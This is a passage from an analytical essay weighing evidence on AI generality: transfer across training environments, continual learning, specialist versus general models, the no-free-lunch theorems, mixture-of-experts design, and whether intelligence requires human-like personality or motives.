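Training in the grid world, by contrast, cut the shop score by almost two thirds. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on this list. In the shop, which has no such list, it often failed to produce a valid action.

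Transfer within an environment was far stronger. After training only on the shop's easier tasks, the same model's score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. Unlike adding a rule to an expert system, training in a new environment also usually did little harm to the network's existing skills. When Xi and colleagues trained a model in the shop and then in the crafting game, it scored 82.5 in the game and kept nearly all its skill in the shop. Training in all five environments one after another gave about the same results as mixing them together.

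This experiment can't rule out a threshold at some larger number of environments. A model trained in one environment is like a network that has practised a single rule, and the networks Raventós and colleagues trained needed thousands of rules to reach their threshold. The success of *Agent-World* doesn't show that language models have passed such a threshold either, because its test tasks were fairly similar to its training tasks. All these environment experiments also used models far smaller than the leading ones.

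### The dispute over what AI companies are doing

AI companies now buy or build many training environments, and people disagree about what this implies. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) takes this as a sign that the models don't learn as people do. An industry builds environments to teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel, whereas people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. Patel argues that building in these skills is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that general intelligence isn't close if they won't.

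He illustrates this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was really a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that." Patel thinks this misses the point because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the job involves other small tasks every day, so a separate training run for each one wouldn't be worth the cost. Human workers are valuable because they can learn such things from a brief explanation.

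One objection is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underestimate how much of a job is specific to one company. Another objection is that companies need only build an automated AI researcher, which could then solve the problem of learning. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build one. He adds that a company with this plan wouldn't need to teach its models to make a consultant's slides.

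The companies' spending is weak evidence by itself, because a company that needs revenue this year has good reason to teach its models Excel now, even if it expects a better learner next year. Patel's dilemma also leaves out a middle case, a system that learns fairly well on the job and does better with a head start, as a newly qualified doctor does. This case is the likely one if learning on the job arrives gradually, over years, as Patel expects.

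Patel's later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives the optimists' answer. They are betting that training on millions of tasks in thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skills, such as making progress for weeks on an open-ended task despite errors and ambiguity. On this view, how well a model learns within a session matters most. If a session could hold six months of experience in a job, the model's weights might never need to change. Models need vastly more training data than people, but the optimists think this doesn't matter, because a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

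Patel calls this an open empirical question, and his main doubt concerns which tasks companies can use for training. A thousand copies of an agent can attempt the same programming problem, each with an identical copy of the code. They can't all try the same purchase on Amazon, because Amazon would detect and block them. Engineers can build imitation websites instead, but nobody can rerun an election, a court case or the founding of a company a thousand times to find out which decision made the difference. The tasks available for training are therefore a biased sample of the tasks people do. They resemble the cap of training tasks in Goddard and colleagues' experiment, except that nobody knows how much of the sphere of possible tasks they cover.

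Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, made the broader claim in a November 2025 interview with Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this a very fundamental problem. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models are like a more extreme version of the first.

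His claim could mean that models need more examples than people to reach the same level, or that they remain worse at new tasks however much they train. Strong evidence supports the first claim, and even the optimists accept it. The second has become harder to defend since he spoke, because GPT-6 Astra learned the unpublished ARC-AGI-3 games efficiently. But those games are small and anyone can replay them, so learning them doesn't settle whether a model could learn to run an election campaign.

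### Learning that lasts beyond a session

Astra learned those games with its weights fixed, so the learning was in its record of the session. Patel had described the strength and weakness of such learning in an earlier essay. When he wrote an essay with a language model, the model's first few paragraphs were bad, but it began to make good suggestions after he rewrote them. By the end of the session it had a subtle grasp of his style, but it kept none of this afterward.

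The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, replied that this was a "Skill Issue", because Patel could have put far more work into his tools. Patel's later essay answers suggestions of this kind. Notes can preserve facts, but he doubts that they can preserve skills. He imagines a series of students who each play the saxophone once, write down what went wrong and hand the notes to the next beginner.

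Keeping the whole session isn't practical for long either. Patel calculates that Llama 3 70B, an open language model, stores about 35 million times more information for each fragment of text in a session than it retained for each fragment of its training text. This lets a model learn a lot from a few examples in a session, but it also means the memory it needs soon becomes enormous.

He describes two ways to move what a model has learned into its weights. One is self-distillation, in which the model with the full record of a long session acts as the teacher. A copy without the record attempts the same work, and training adjusts the copy's weights until its predictions match the teacher's. The copy should then keep what helped with the work without memorising the entire transcript. Nobody has to grade the work, but the method can only preserve what the model learned during the session.

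Patel also suggests, in what he calls a more speculative idea, that the model could build a simulation of its workplace and practise there. EfficientZero, a game-playing program, already does something similar. After two hours of play on an unfamiliar Atari game, it would probably beat a human novice, partly because it plays dozens of imagined games for every real step. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and if the simulation is wrong, the model will practise the wrong thing.

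If either method worked reliably, premise 2 would depend much less on the builders. They would still choose where to send the system, but they wouldn't have to prepare an environment for each new job.

### Telling wide coverage from transfer

A company could train a model on so many tasks that it seemed general, like the colour table, even though almost nothing it learned transferred to new tasks. Researchers could use several measurements to distinguish such a model from one whose skills do transfer.

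The most direct test is to exclude some kinds of environment from training and increase the number of others, keeping the total amount of practice fixed. If skills transfer, the model's score on the excluded kinds will rise as the number of training environments grows, but if the model is only learning more separate tasks, that score will stay flat. Sancaktar and colleagues ran an experiment like this, but it compares only one environment with four. A convincing version would go up to thousands and exclude a kind as different from the rest as customer service is from programming.

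The excluded tasks should also vary in how far they are from the training set. If the system only has wide coverage, its performance should drop sharply just outside that set, as Lenat and Feigenbaum said happens with expert systems, rather than decline gradually as it would with transfer. There is no general measure of distance, so experimenters could change one thing at a time, such as the tools, the rules or the kind of feedback. The grid-world result suggests first changing any help the training environment provides that other environments lack.

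Another sign that earlier training transfers would be that the thousandth environment takes much less practice to master than the tenth did. AI companies could calculate this from their own training records. The comparable figure for Cyc was the price of adding a new assertion. Companies could also look at their own purchases, since a company whose models learned unfamiliar software as readily as a new employee does would have little reason to keep paying for imitations of that software to train them on.

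## One general system or many specialists

Companies that train one model in thousands of environments are betting that a single system can do almost anything. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that this is the wrong goal. Yann LeCun, a co-author, thinks the idea of general intelligence is itself a mistake. If they are right, premise 3 describes something that even people don't have.

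### The case for specialists

They argue that evolution made people good at what kept them alive, such as walking, seeing and planning. People can also learn chess, but not well. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human player ever, yet it isn't hard to write a program that beats him easily, so he is good only by human standards. On this view, people think they are general because they judge generality by the tasks they can do. *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) makes a similar case and draws the engineering lesson that a mind that does everything will be like a Swiss army knife, worse at each job than the proper tool.

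A similar trade-off in machine learning is called negative transfer. When one network learns several tasks, they share the same weights, so training on one task can make the network worse at another. For example, the model trained in a grid world lost its ability to do shopping tasks.

The main success story for specialists is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. It compares the protein with its evolutionary relatives, because positions that mutate together often touch in the folded molecule. It was trained on about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined. In a blind competition in 2020, its median score was 92.4 out of 100, far ahead of every rival. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system asked to both predict protein structures and fold laundry could match AlphaFold, unless it contained a separate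 protein specialist.

Some researchers propose replacing the idea of general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", the capacity to adapt to surpass people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how fast a system learns new skills, because a list of skills would never be complete. This is close to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they reject the label "general".

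That refusal is mostly about terminology. A system that met their definition would outperform people at any human task after some practice, which is more than most definitions of general intelligence require. They also think fast adaptation depends on a world model and broad knowledge learned from unlabelled data. The finished experts in their plan are specialised, but whatever produces them is very general. Their stronger claim, which relies on a theorem, is that breadth always reduces performance.

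### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems. Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact statement. There is a finite number of places to search, and a problem f assigns each place one of a finite number of values. An algorithm looks in one place at a time, never in the same place twice, and sees only the values it has found so far. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of looks m, any way c of scoring the values found, and any score k,

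Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b)))

The sums run over every possible problem f. Y(f, m, a) is the sequence of values that algorithm a finds at the first m points it checks, and δ is 1 if its two arguments are equal and 0 otherwise. Each side counts the problems on which its algorithm scores exactly k, and the two counts are always equal.

An example with four closed boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are 16 possible arrangements. One searcher opens the boxes from left to right and another from right to left. Each finds a coin on the first try in 8 arrangements, on the second in 4, on the third in 2 and on the fourth in 1, and the last arrangement has no coins. A searcher who uses the contents of the opened boxes to choose the next one gets the same numbers, because across all 16 arrangements those contents carry no information about the unopened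 boxes.

Now suppose that whoever hides the coins always fills the boxes from the left without gaps. Only five arrangements are then possible, with zero, one, two, three or four coins. The table shows how many times each searcher finds a coin in the first box.

| Searcher | All 16 arrangements | The 5 without gaps | The other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Right to left | 8 | 1 | 7 |

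The searcher who starts on the left does four times as well in the tidy world, but does worse overall in the other 11 arrangements, by exactly enough to cancel the gain. The searcher loses nothing if those arrangements never occur.

Under a sharper version of the theorem, all algorithms perform equally on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the places in any of those problems always produces another problem in the set. The four arrangements with exactly one coin meet this condition, and every searcher needs 2.5 attempts on average to find the coin. The five tidy arrangements don't, since moving a lone coin from the first box to the second leaves a gap. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 31 of the 65,535 possible sets of arrangements meet the condition. Sets of practical problems usually fail it too, because neighbouring places tend to have similar values, as heights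 on a hill do, and shuffling destroys that pattern.

The theorem is still useful. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that it was never meant to suggest that all problems are equally likely. Its lesson is that an algorithm does well only if it suits the problems it is applied to. Knowing that the real world has structure isn't enough to choose an algorithm, because some, such as the right-to-left searcher, still do badly there.

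The same holds for learning. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) describes an unknown rule that turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into another number in that range. It turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11. Almost anyone would guess that it turns 0 into 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit those three examples, and they divide equally among the 19 possible answers for 0. A learner can't find out from experience alone which rules to expect, because the same counting applies to the sequence of problems it has met, so something has to favour some rules from the start. In the paper's toy version of evolution, each creature has one rule wired into it, and every possible rule is represented. The creatures face one test a day, and those that answer wrongly die. After three days, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth.

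Every learner has a bias, and specialists make sense only if different fields need different biases. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) found in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that a bias towards simplicity works in many fields. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays, rearranged the numbers into pictures and gave them to networks designed for recognising images. The networks still generalised, although the pictures did not resemble natural images. Language models assigned higher probability to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, even with random weights and no training. Real data from different fields was also far more compressible than random data, which makes up nearly all of the possible data the theorem averages over. A single learner that can represent many rules but is biased towards simple ones can therefore serve many fields.

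Ebtekar and colleagues studied an ideal general learner that considers every possible program and gives more weight to short ones, meaning those that are easy to write with the information already at hand. They proved that a rival can out-predict this learner only to the extent that the rival's own code already contains information about the data. The ideal learner has unlimited computing power, so the proof doesn't rule out specialists that win by being faster. But much of AlphaFold's lead comes from what its designers and training data supplied about proteins, and a general system could have that information too.

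Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem as an argument about resources, in which a system that divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a different claim, and it assumes that nothing learned for one task helps with another. The theorem is also hard to use in favour of a team of specialists. *Odds Law* (2026) applies it to systems that combine several solvers and concludes that, averaged over all problems, combining them gives no advantage either. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes a more modest point that still holds, which is that nobody can call a learner general without specifying, at least roughly, the range of tasks. That is a good reason to reject "general" in the sense of "good at everything conceivable", but premise 3 doesn't need that sense.

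### General or universal

LeCun put the case against generality more bluntly on a podcast in December 2025, calling the concept "complete BS". Fast Company (2025) quotes him as saying that people are general in all the problems they can imagine, but that there are many they can't imagine. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder reports the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, but argued that brains are general in the sense that a Turing machine is. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation, and a system with that kind of architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

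Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite. They are right that the fraction is tiny. For example, a rule might assign yes or no to every possible way of filling in a questionnaire with 100 yes-or-no questions. Writing down a typical rule of this kind takes 2^100 bits, about 10^30, which is more than any brain could hold. But a typical rule is just a long list of arbitrary answers. "Yes, if more than half the answers are yes" fits in one line, and so do most rules that anyone has a use for. Nearly all the problems people can't handle are therefore ones that nobody needs to solve.

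Hassabis's argument has a different weakness. It would also apply to a home computer from the 1980s, which is an approximate Turing machine too, and nobody thinks that was generally intelligent. His point about chess is better. LeCun had said that people are terrible at the game because they can't hold enough positions in memory. Hassabis replied that it's amazing people invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. So people do succeed at tasks nobody prepared them for, which is the ability that the amended premise 3 requires, and losing to a chess program doesn't show that they lack it.

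### When general models meet specialists

Looking at results makes it easier to settle whether breadth reduces performance in practice. OpenAI published an unusually direct comparison in February 2025, in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, its researchers had built a specialist called o1-ioi by giving a general reasoning model extra training on programming and adding a hand-designed strategy. The system wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike on test inputs, ranked them and submitted the best within the limit of 50 attempts. It scored 213 points, about the middle of the field. With 10,000 attempts allowed, it scored 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

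A later general model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems with only 50 attempts and without the hand-built strategy. It had learned some of the tricks by itself, such as writing a slow but simple program to check the answers of its fast one. On Codeforces, a site for programming contests, o3 reached a rating of 2,724, compared with 2,214 for o1-ioi.

This shows that a few months of general progress improved results more than a hand-built strategy for one contest. It doesn't show that specialising is useless, because o3 was also a newer model trained with much more reinforcement learning, a good deal of it on code. A fairer test would specialise o3 in the same way and measure the difference. Goldfeder and colleagues could reply that the strategy was domain knowledge, which they agree tends to work less well than adding computing power, and that they defend concentrating on one domain, however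 the system learns it.

Mathematics followed the same pattern. In 2024 Google DeepMind tried two specialists, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first translated the problems into a formal language, some solutions took up to three days, and the pair scored 28 points out of 42, one short of gold. In 2025 a version of the company's general model Gemini scored 35, working in ordinary language within the contest's time limit, and an experimental OpenAI model got the same score. The problems differed between the years, and Google had prepared Gemini with a collection of good solutions and some hints on Olympiad problems. But general models have since gone well beyond school contests. In July 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao described in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* how a counterexample found with Anthropic's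 general model Fable disproved the conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, in three or more dimensions.

Specialist systems still lead in chess, as do dedicated networks in predicting protein structures and forecasting the weather. When language models played a chess tournament in August 2025, Carlsen estimated the rating of the winner, o3, at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. The best chess engines are rated above 3,500. These tasks depend on very fast search or on data that look nothing like text. Breadth seems to help in programming and mathematics because they draw on reasoning that many other tasks also use.

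The comparison is also less clear because a general model can use specialists. It can run AlphaFold to predict a protein's shape, and it can run a chess engine, or write one, to find a move. It doesn't have to be the best at everything if it can choose the right specialist.

### General intelligence as a set of services

Drexler had proposed something like this on a larger scale in 2019. His comprehensive AI services would be many specialized systems instead of a single mind. One service translates, another designs circuits, a third checks the designs for faults, and each gets a limited task with a limited budget and returns a result. Someone who needs a service that doesn't exist yet orders it, and other services collect the data, train the system and test it. Drexler distinguished the ability to learn from competence at a task. People use the same brain for both, but engineers can train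 a system in one place and use a fixed copy in another.

Critics mostly doubted that such a collection would stay competitive. The writer Gwern Branwen had already argued in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that systems which only give answers would lose to systems that act. An agent doesn't have to wait for a human to approve each step, and it can choose its own data, experiments and computations, which makes it better even at giving answers. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Drexler's report in 2019, agreed that services might replace people in most difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything. He was less convinced that the services would make such a system unnecessary.

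Branwen and Drexler were each partly right. AI companies now sell general agents, as Branwen expected, and they built a general model first rather than assembling it from narrow parts. But they deploy it much as Drexler described, by running many copies of one model on separate, limited tasks. Drexler missed that the translator, the circuit designer and the checker could all be the same model with different instructions. This weakens the main economic reason for narrow services, since training one model for all three jobs may cost less than training three.

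### Experts inside one network

Goldfeder and colleagues think that specialisation has returned even in large language models, because many of them use a design called a mixture of experts. In an ordinary transformer, every fragment of text passes through all the weights in every layer. In a mixture of experts, part of each layer is divided into alternative blocks, the "experts", and a small component called the router selects which of them to use for each fragment.

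Suppose a layer has eight experts and the next fragment is "fever". The router gives each expert a score, and only the top two run. If their scores are 2 and 1, a standard formula converts these to 73% and 27%, and the layer adds the two outputs in those proportions. The next fragment may go to a different pair, and so may "fever" in the next layer. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, works this way. It has about 47 billion weights but uses only 13 billion of them for any one fragment, so it needs much less computation than its size suggests.

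Developers of a mixture-of-experts model don't assign its experts subjects such as medicine or law. Training adjusts the router and the experts together to predict text. Mistral's researchers found no obvious division by topic in which experts handled which texts. Papers on biology and philosophy went to much the same experts, and the router responded more to syntax, such as the indentation in computer code. Other models, including the open model OLMoE, do show some division by subject, but their experts still share the rest of the network and can't do anything alone. Using experts this way saves computation, and it is weak evidence that a broad system has to be made up of narrow ones.

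### When a collection counts as one intelligence

The distinction between one general system and many specialists hardly matters under Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, because a thousand services behind one interface are a single agent if they behave like one. Human minds may also be made of many parts. Kelly borrows Marvin Minsky's description of them as societies of minds, and Goldfeder and colleagues call the brain a system of systems.

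Whether a collection of specialist programs counts as general depends on who combines their advice. If a hospital has one program for infections, one for fluids and one for drug interactions, and a doctor decides which to consult and what to do when they disagree, much of the generality comes from the doctor. MYCIN's good scores depended on people in the same way. The collection itself is general only if it can take a patient with an unfamiliar complaint, work out which programs are relevant, and reconcile their advice without the doctor.

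Combining specialists takes more than sending each question to one of them. McCarthy's example of the horse at the birthday party needs a specialist on horses and another on parties, and either alone would give half an answer. Lenat and Feigenbaum expected collections of expert systems to fail on such questions. Language models have made combining specialists much easier, since they can pass results to each other in plain English. But *Odds Law* argues that combining solvers doesn't create reliability, and only carries information that some solver or checker already has to the place where a decision is made. If no part of the hospital's system has any information about cholera, no arrangement of the parts will supply it, so at least one part has to be able to learn.

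A collection should also keep what it learns and share it among its parts. Suppose the program for infections detects that a local laboratory's results are unreliable. In a single mind, that discovery would immediately affect every decision that depends on the laboratory. With separate services, someone may have to update each of the others. A collection that routes new problems, combines its parts and spreads what it learns without human help is one general intelligence for the purposes of premise 3, whatever its internal structure. Such a collection is the best prospect for the old argument about expert systems, though its routing and learning parts can't themselves be expert systems of the old kind.

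### How even current breadth is

A general system could still be very uneven. In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and more than thirty co-authors tried to measure this in *A Definition of AGI*. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They scored ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10 points.

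| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total gives every ability the same weight and lets a strength in one make up for a weakness in another. Multiplying the scores instead, on the theory that a mind is only as good as its weakest part, would give both models zero, because neither could store anything new after a session ended. The profile is also more than a year old, and the ARC-AGI-3 results show that reasoning on new problems, at least, has improved a great deal since then.

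Other researchers have looked for a common factor, a single quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores on different tests. Psychologists found one in humans more than a century ago, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac reported the same pattern in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests, and larger models scored higher on the common factor. An earlier study of 29 models on 27 tasks, by Ryan Burnell and colleagues, found that three factors fitted the scores better than one. These corresponded roughly to reasoning, comprehension and plain prediction of text.

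Accumulating specialized knowledge can produce a common factor even without general intelligence. Suppose three companies sell look-up tables with 100, 200 and 400 entries on each of medicine, law and chess. The largest table scores highest in every subject and the scores correlate perfectly, but none of the tables helps with a question it doesn't contain. Similarly, a company with more money for training will tend to improve its model at everything it trains for. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflects intelligence or achievement.

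Kriuk (2026) argues in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* that scale has only turned narrow intelligence into "broader narrow intelligence". He grants that large models cover an enormous range of tasks, but argues that people still choose the prompts, data and training settings, and that a transformer keeps the same structure even when a problem suits a decision tree. His point about human choices is fair and fits the way companies buy training environments. His point about structure is weaker, because a language model can write and run a decision tree without changing its own structure, much as a statistician can.

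The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues drew the opposite conclusion in *Nature* in February 2026. They argued that AI already has human-level intelligence by any reasonable standard, and that people resist this because they expect things of machines that they would never expect of a person, such as mastery of every field. In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Patrick Lin suspected, after a quick look, that the argument relied too heavily on behaviour and the Turing test. That objection has little force against premise 3, which is itself about behaviour. Goldfeder and colleagues raise a more relevant objection, citing a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Most adults pass, but a language model cannot begin without a robot.

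Weeks before the *Nature* article, Hassabis told an audience at Davos that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). By his company's developer conference that spring, he thought it was possible within five years, The Decoder reports. Hassabis had defended the concept of general intelligence against LeCun but did not think anyone had built it, while Chen and colleagues, applying a different threshold to much the same evidence, thought it had arrived.

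The most important unevenness in AI's abilities may be between verifiable and open-ended tasks, rather than between subjects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two. Developers can train a model on millions of attempts at proofs or code because a program can check them, but a program can't check whether a business strategy was wise. On this account, current models are an unfamiliar kind of specialist, whose speciality is every task that can be graded. That range is enormous and keeps growing as people find ways to grade more tasks. But a system limited to it would fail the amended premise 3, because the tasks nobody prepared it for include many that nobody knows how to grade.

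## Intelligence told apart from personality and motives

Premise 4 holds that no step in broadening a system requires a human personality or human emotions. This can be hard to picture, because every generally intelligent being most people have met also had moods, ambitions and an inner life. Testing the premise starts with separating intelligence from the personality and motives that always accompany it in people.

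### Five things that come together in people

Cognitive ability is skill at learning, reasoning and solving problems. Personality consists of lasting tendencies, while an emotion, such as fear or anger, is a shorter-lived state that changes what someone notices and does.

A motive is an outcome that a system's own choices steer towards. It differs from a goal in premise 1, which is only a standard that people use to judge success. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky, 2011) illustrates the difference with a toaster. Its designer meant it to make toast, but nothing inside the toaster represents that purpose, so a cloth put in the slot may catch fire.

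Conscious feeling is the capacity for experience, such as the feeling of pain. Bostrom and Yudkowsky call this sentience.

| Case | Ability | Personality | Emotion | Motive | Conscious feeling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | superb, but only at chess | a playing style at most | none | winning the game | almost certainly none |
| Calm expert | high in one field | hard to upset | yes | yes | yes |
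| Very able person with no ambition | high in many fields | unambitious | yes | modest ones | yes |
| Thermostat | almost none | none | none | a set temperature | almost certainly none |

A thermostat has a motive only in a minimal sense. Unlike a toaster, it stores a target temperature and acts to reach it, but it can't predict that an open window will cool the room.

Composure is a personality trait. A surgeon who stays calm while a patient bleeds heavily still has emotions, though they may seem to act on intelligence alone. Anyone who imagines a general AI as an unusually calm professional has given it a human personality without noticing.

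Deep Blue is a better example. According to *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, an up-and-coming human player who suddenly lost all enjoyment of chess and desire to excel at it would be crippled. Deep Blue beat the world champion without either. We can be sure it had neither because its programmers understood all its code. So something people need for a task may be unnecessary for a machine that does the task differently. Chess is only one task, though, and premise 4 is about general intelligence.

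### Ability and personality in people

Psychologists usually describe personality with five broad traits: openness to new ideas and experiences, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). If high ability required a particular temperament, able people should differ clearly from others on some of these traits.

The psychologists Kevin Stanek and Deniz Ones compiled the largest collection of evidence on how personality relates to intelligence. According to *Our Methodology*, a chapter of their book, the collection draws on 1,325 studies from more than 50 countries, with millions of participants. *Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) gives the correlation between each trait and general mental ability. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two don't rise or fall together. The last column of the table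 converts each correlation into the chance that someone of above-average ability is also above average on the trait, assuming both follow a bell curve.

| Trait | Correlation | People studied | Chance of being above average on the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest in ideas (part of openness) | .40 | 27,990 | 63% |
| Openness | .26 | 280,446 | 58% |
| Ambition | .06 | 46,473 | 52% |
| Striving for achievement | .04 | 69,656 | 51% |
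| Conscientiousness | .01 | 345,165 | 50% |
| Agreeableness | −.01 | 329,621 | 50% |
| Extraversion | −.02 | 393,929 | 49% |
| Neuroticism | −.08 | 403,087 | 47% |

Of the traits examined, interest in ideas had the strongest correlation with intelligence. This makes sense, since people who are good at thinking have more reason to enjoy it. The artistic side of openness had a correlation of only .06, and politeness and cooperation had correlations of zero. Earlier meta-analyses found similar figures for the broad traits. *Is There a “Gifted Personality”?*, a study of members of the high-IQ society Mensa, cites correlations of .25 to .33 for openness and −.10 to −.15 for neuroticism.

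The very able person with no ambition is also common. On these figures, about 48% of people with above-average ability have below-average ambition.

*Of Anchors & Sails*, the book presenting the results, argues that traits other than openness also have notable links to ability, including industriousness (.32), compassion (.26) and an uneven temper (−.29). But those three figures depend heavily on Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high-school students that supplied about 355,000 people, 99% of the total for compassion. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones recalculated the correlations without that survey. They found .13 for industriousness, −.01 for compassion and −.08 for uneven temper, while the figures in the table above didn't change. The safest reading is that ability has a moderate link with intellectual curiosity and weak links with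 most other traits.

Even the weak links between personality and intelligence may not reflect differences in ability. Test anxiety correlated −.20 with general mental ability, but this may be because nervous people score lower on a test than they could at home.

### Why people are weak evidence about machines

These results show that ability and temperament vary largely independently among people. But everyone in the studies had emotions, so the results don't show that intelligence can work without them. Similarly, the exact amount of oil in the engine hardly correlates with top speed among well-maintained cars, yet no ordinary petrol engine runs for long without oil.

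In a chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, Yudkowsky (2006) explained why people have so much in common. Suppose a biological mechanism needs ten genes, each present in half the population. If the genes are independent, only one person in 1,024 has all ten, so evolution can hardly build anything on top of that mechanism. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal in a sexually reproducing species. In every known culture, people experience joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise. Personality tests measure differences in how this shared machinery is tuned.

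Intelligence tests also measure only differences among people. Yudkowsky distinguishes the common factor in human test scores from general intelligence, the capacity that separates people from other species. He compares differences in the common factor to differences of a millimetre in height "among a species of giants". A correlation between small differences in test scores and in personality can't show whether general intelligence could work without a human-like personality.

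The correlation between intelligence and openness in people does not show that a capable machine must be curious. To test whether intelligence needs emotion, researchers have to study people who lack some of the capacity for emotion, such as the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients with brain damage, or machines that never had it.

### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky's chapter contains an earlier version of Bostrom's picture, in which human minds are a small cluster among all possible minds. In Yudkowsky's version, two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia.

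Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that artificial minds need not have human motives. A superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best human minds in practically every field, might aim only to make as many paperclips as possible. It could also aim to serve people and have no desire to free itself, although humans are rarely willing slaves. Its inner life, if it had one, might also be very different from ours.

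The argument is that human minds are alike because they share an evolutionary history, and that an engineer can build a mind without that history, so intelligence alone is no reason to expect human traits. The number of possible minds adds little to this argument, because nobody picks AI designs at random. Human-like minds could be a tiny fraction of possible minds and still make up most of those that engineers build. *Counting Arguments and AI* makes the same objection to careless uses of the no-free-lunch theorems.

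People easily read human motives into machines. Yudkowsky compares this to old science-fiction magazine covers on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably never asked why an insect would find her attractive. He also describes an experiment by psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, in which people read stories about a computer whose sensors covered the whole Earth. When they answered questions about the stories or retold them, they often treated the computer as if it were in one place and did one thing at a time. People may imagine an AI as human even when they accept that it is unlike one.

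The claim that AI systems will turn on us because we made them work without pay contains the same mistake. The If Anyone Builds It supplement argues that a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry that produces vengefulness in people. It also describes the opposite error of assuming that anything unlike a human must be rigid and limited. In 1989 Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him. Seven years later, Deep Blue sacrificed a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". The computer had found the move by searching an enormous number of positions.

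### Any intelligence with any goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis of 2012, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, is a more precise claim. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, so it is a kind of motive. His case for the thesis runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.
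2. An agent can use this skill to pursue any end.
3. Becoming more skilled doesn't by itself give the agent a different end.

Therefore, high intelligence is compatible with almost any end.

The first step is a definition. A navigation program illustrates the second, since it uses the same method to find a route to a hospital or a casino. AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, is an extreme case because it plans in the same way whatever its environment rewards. Similarly, two robots with opposite goals could share one of the world models discussed earlier.

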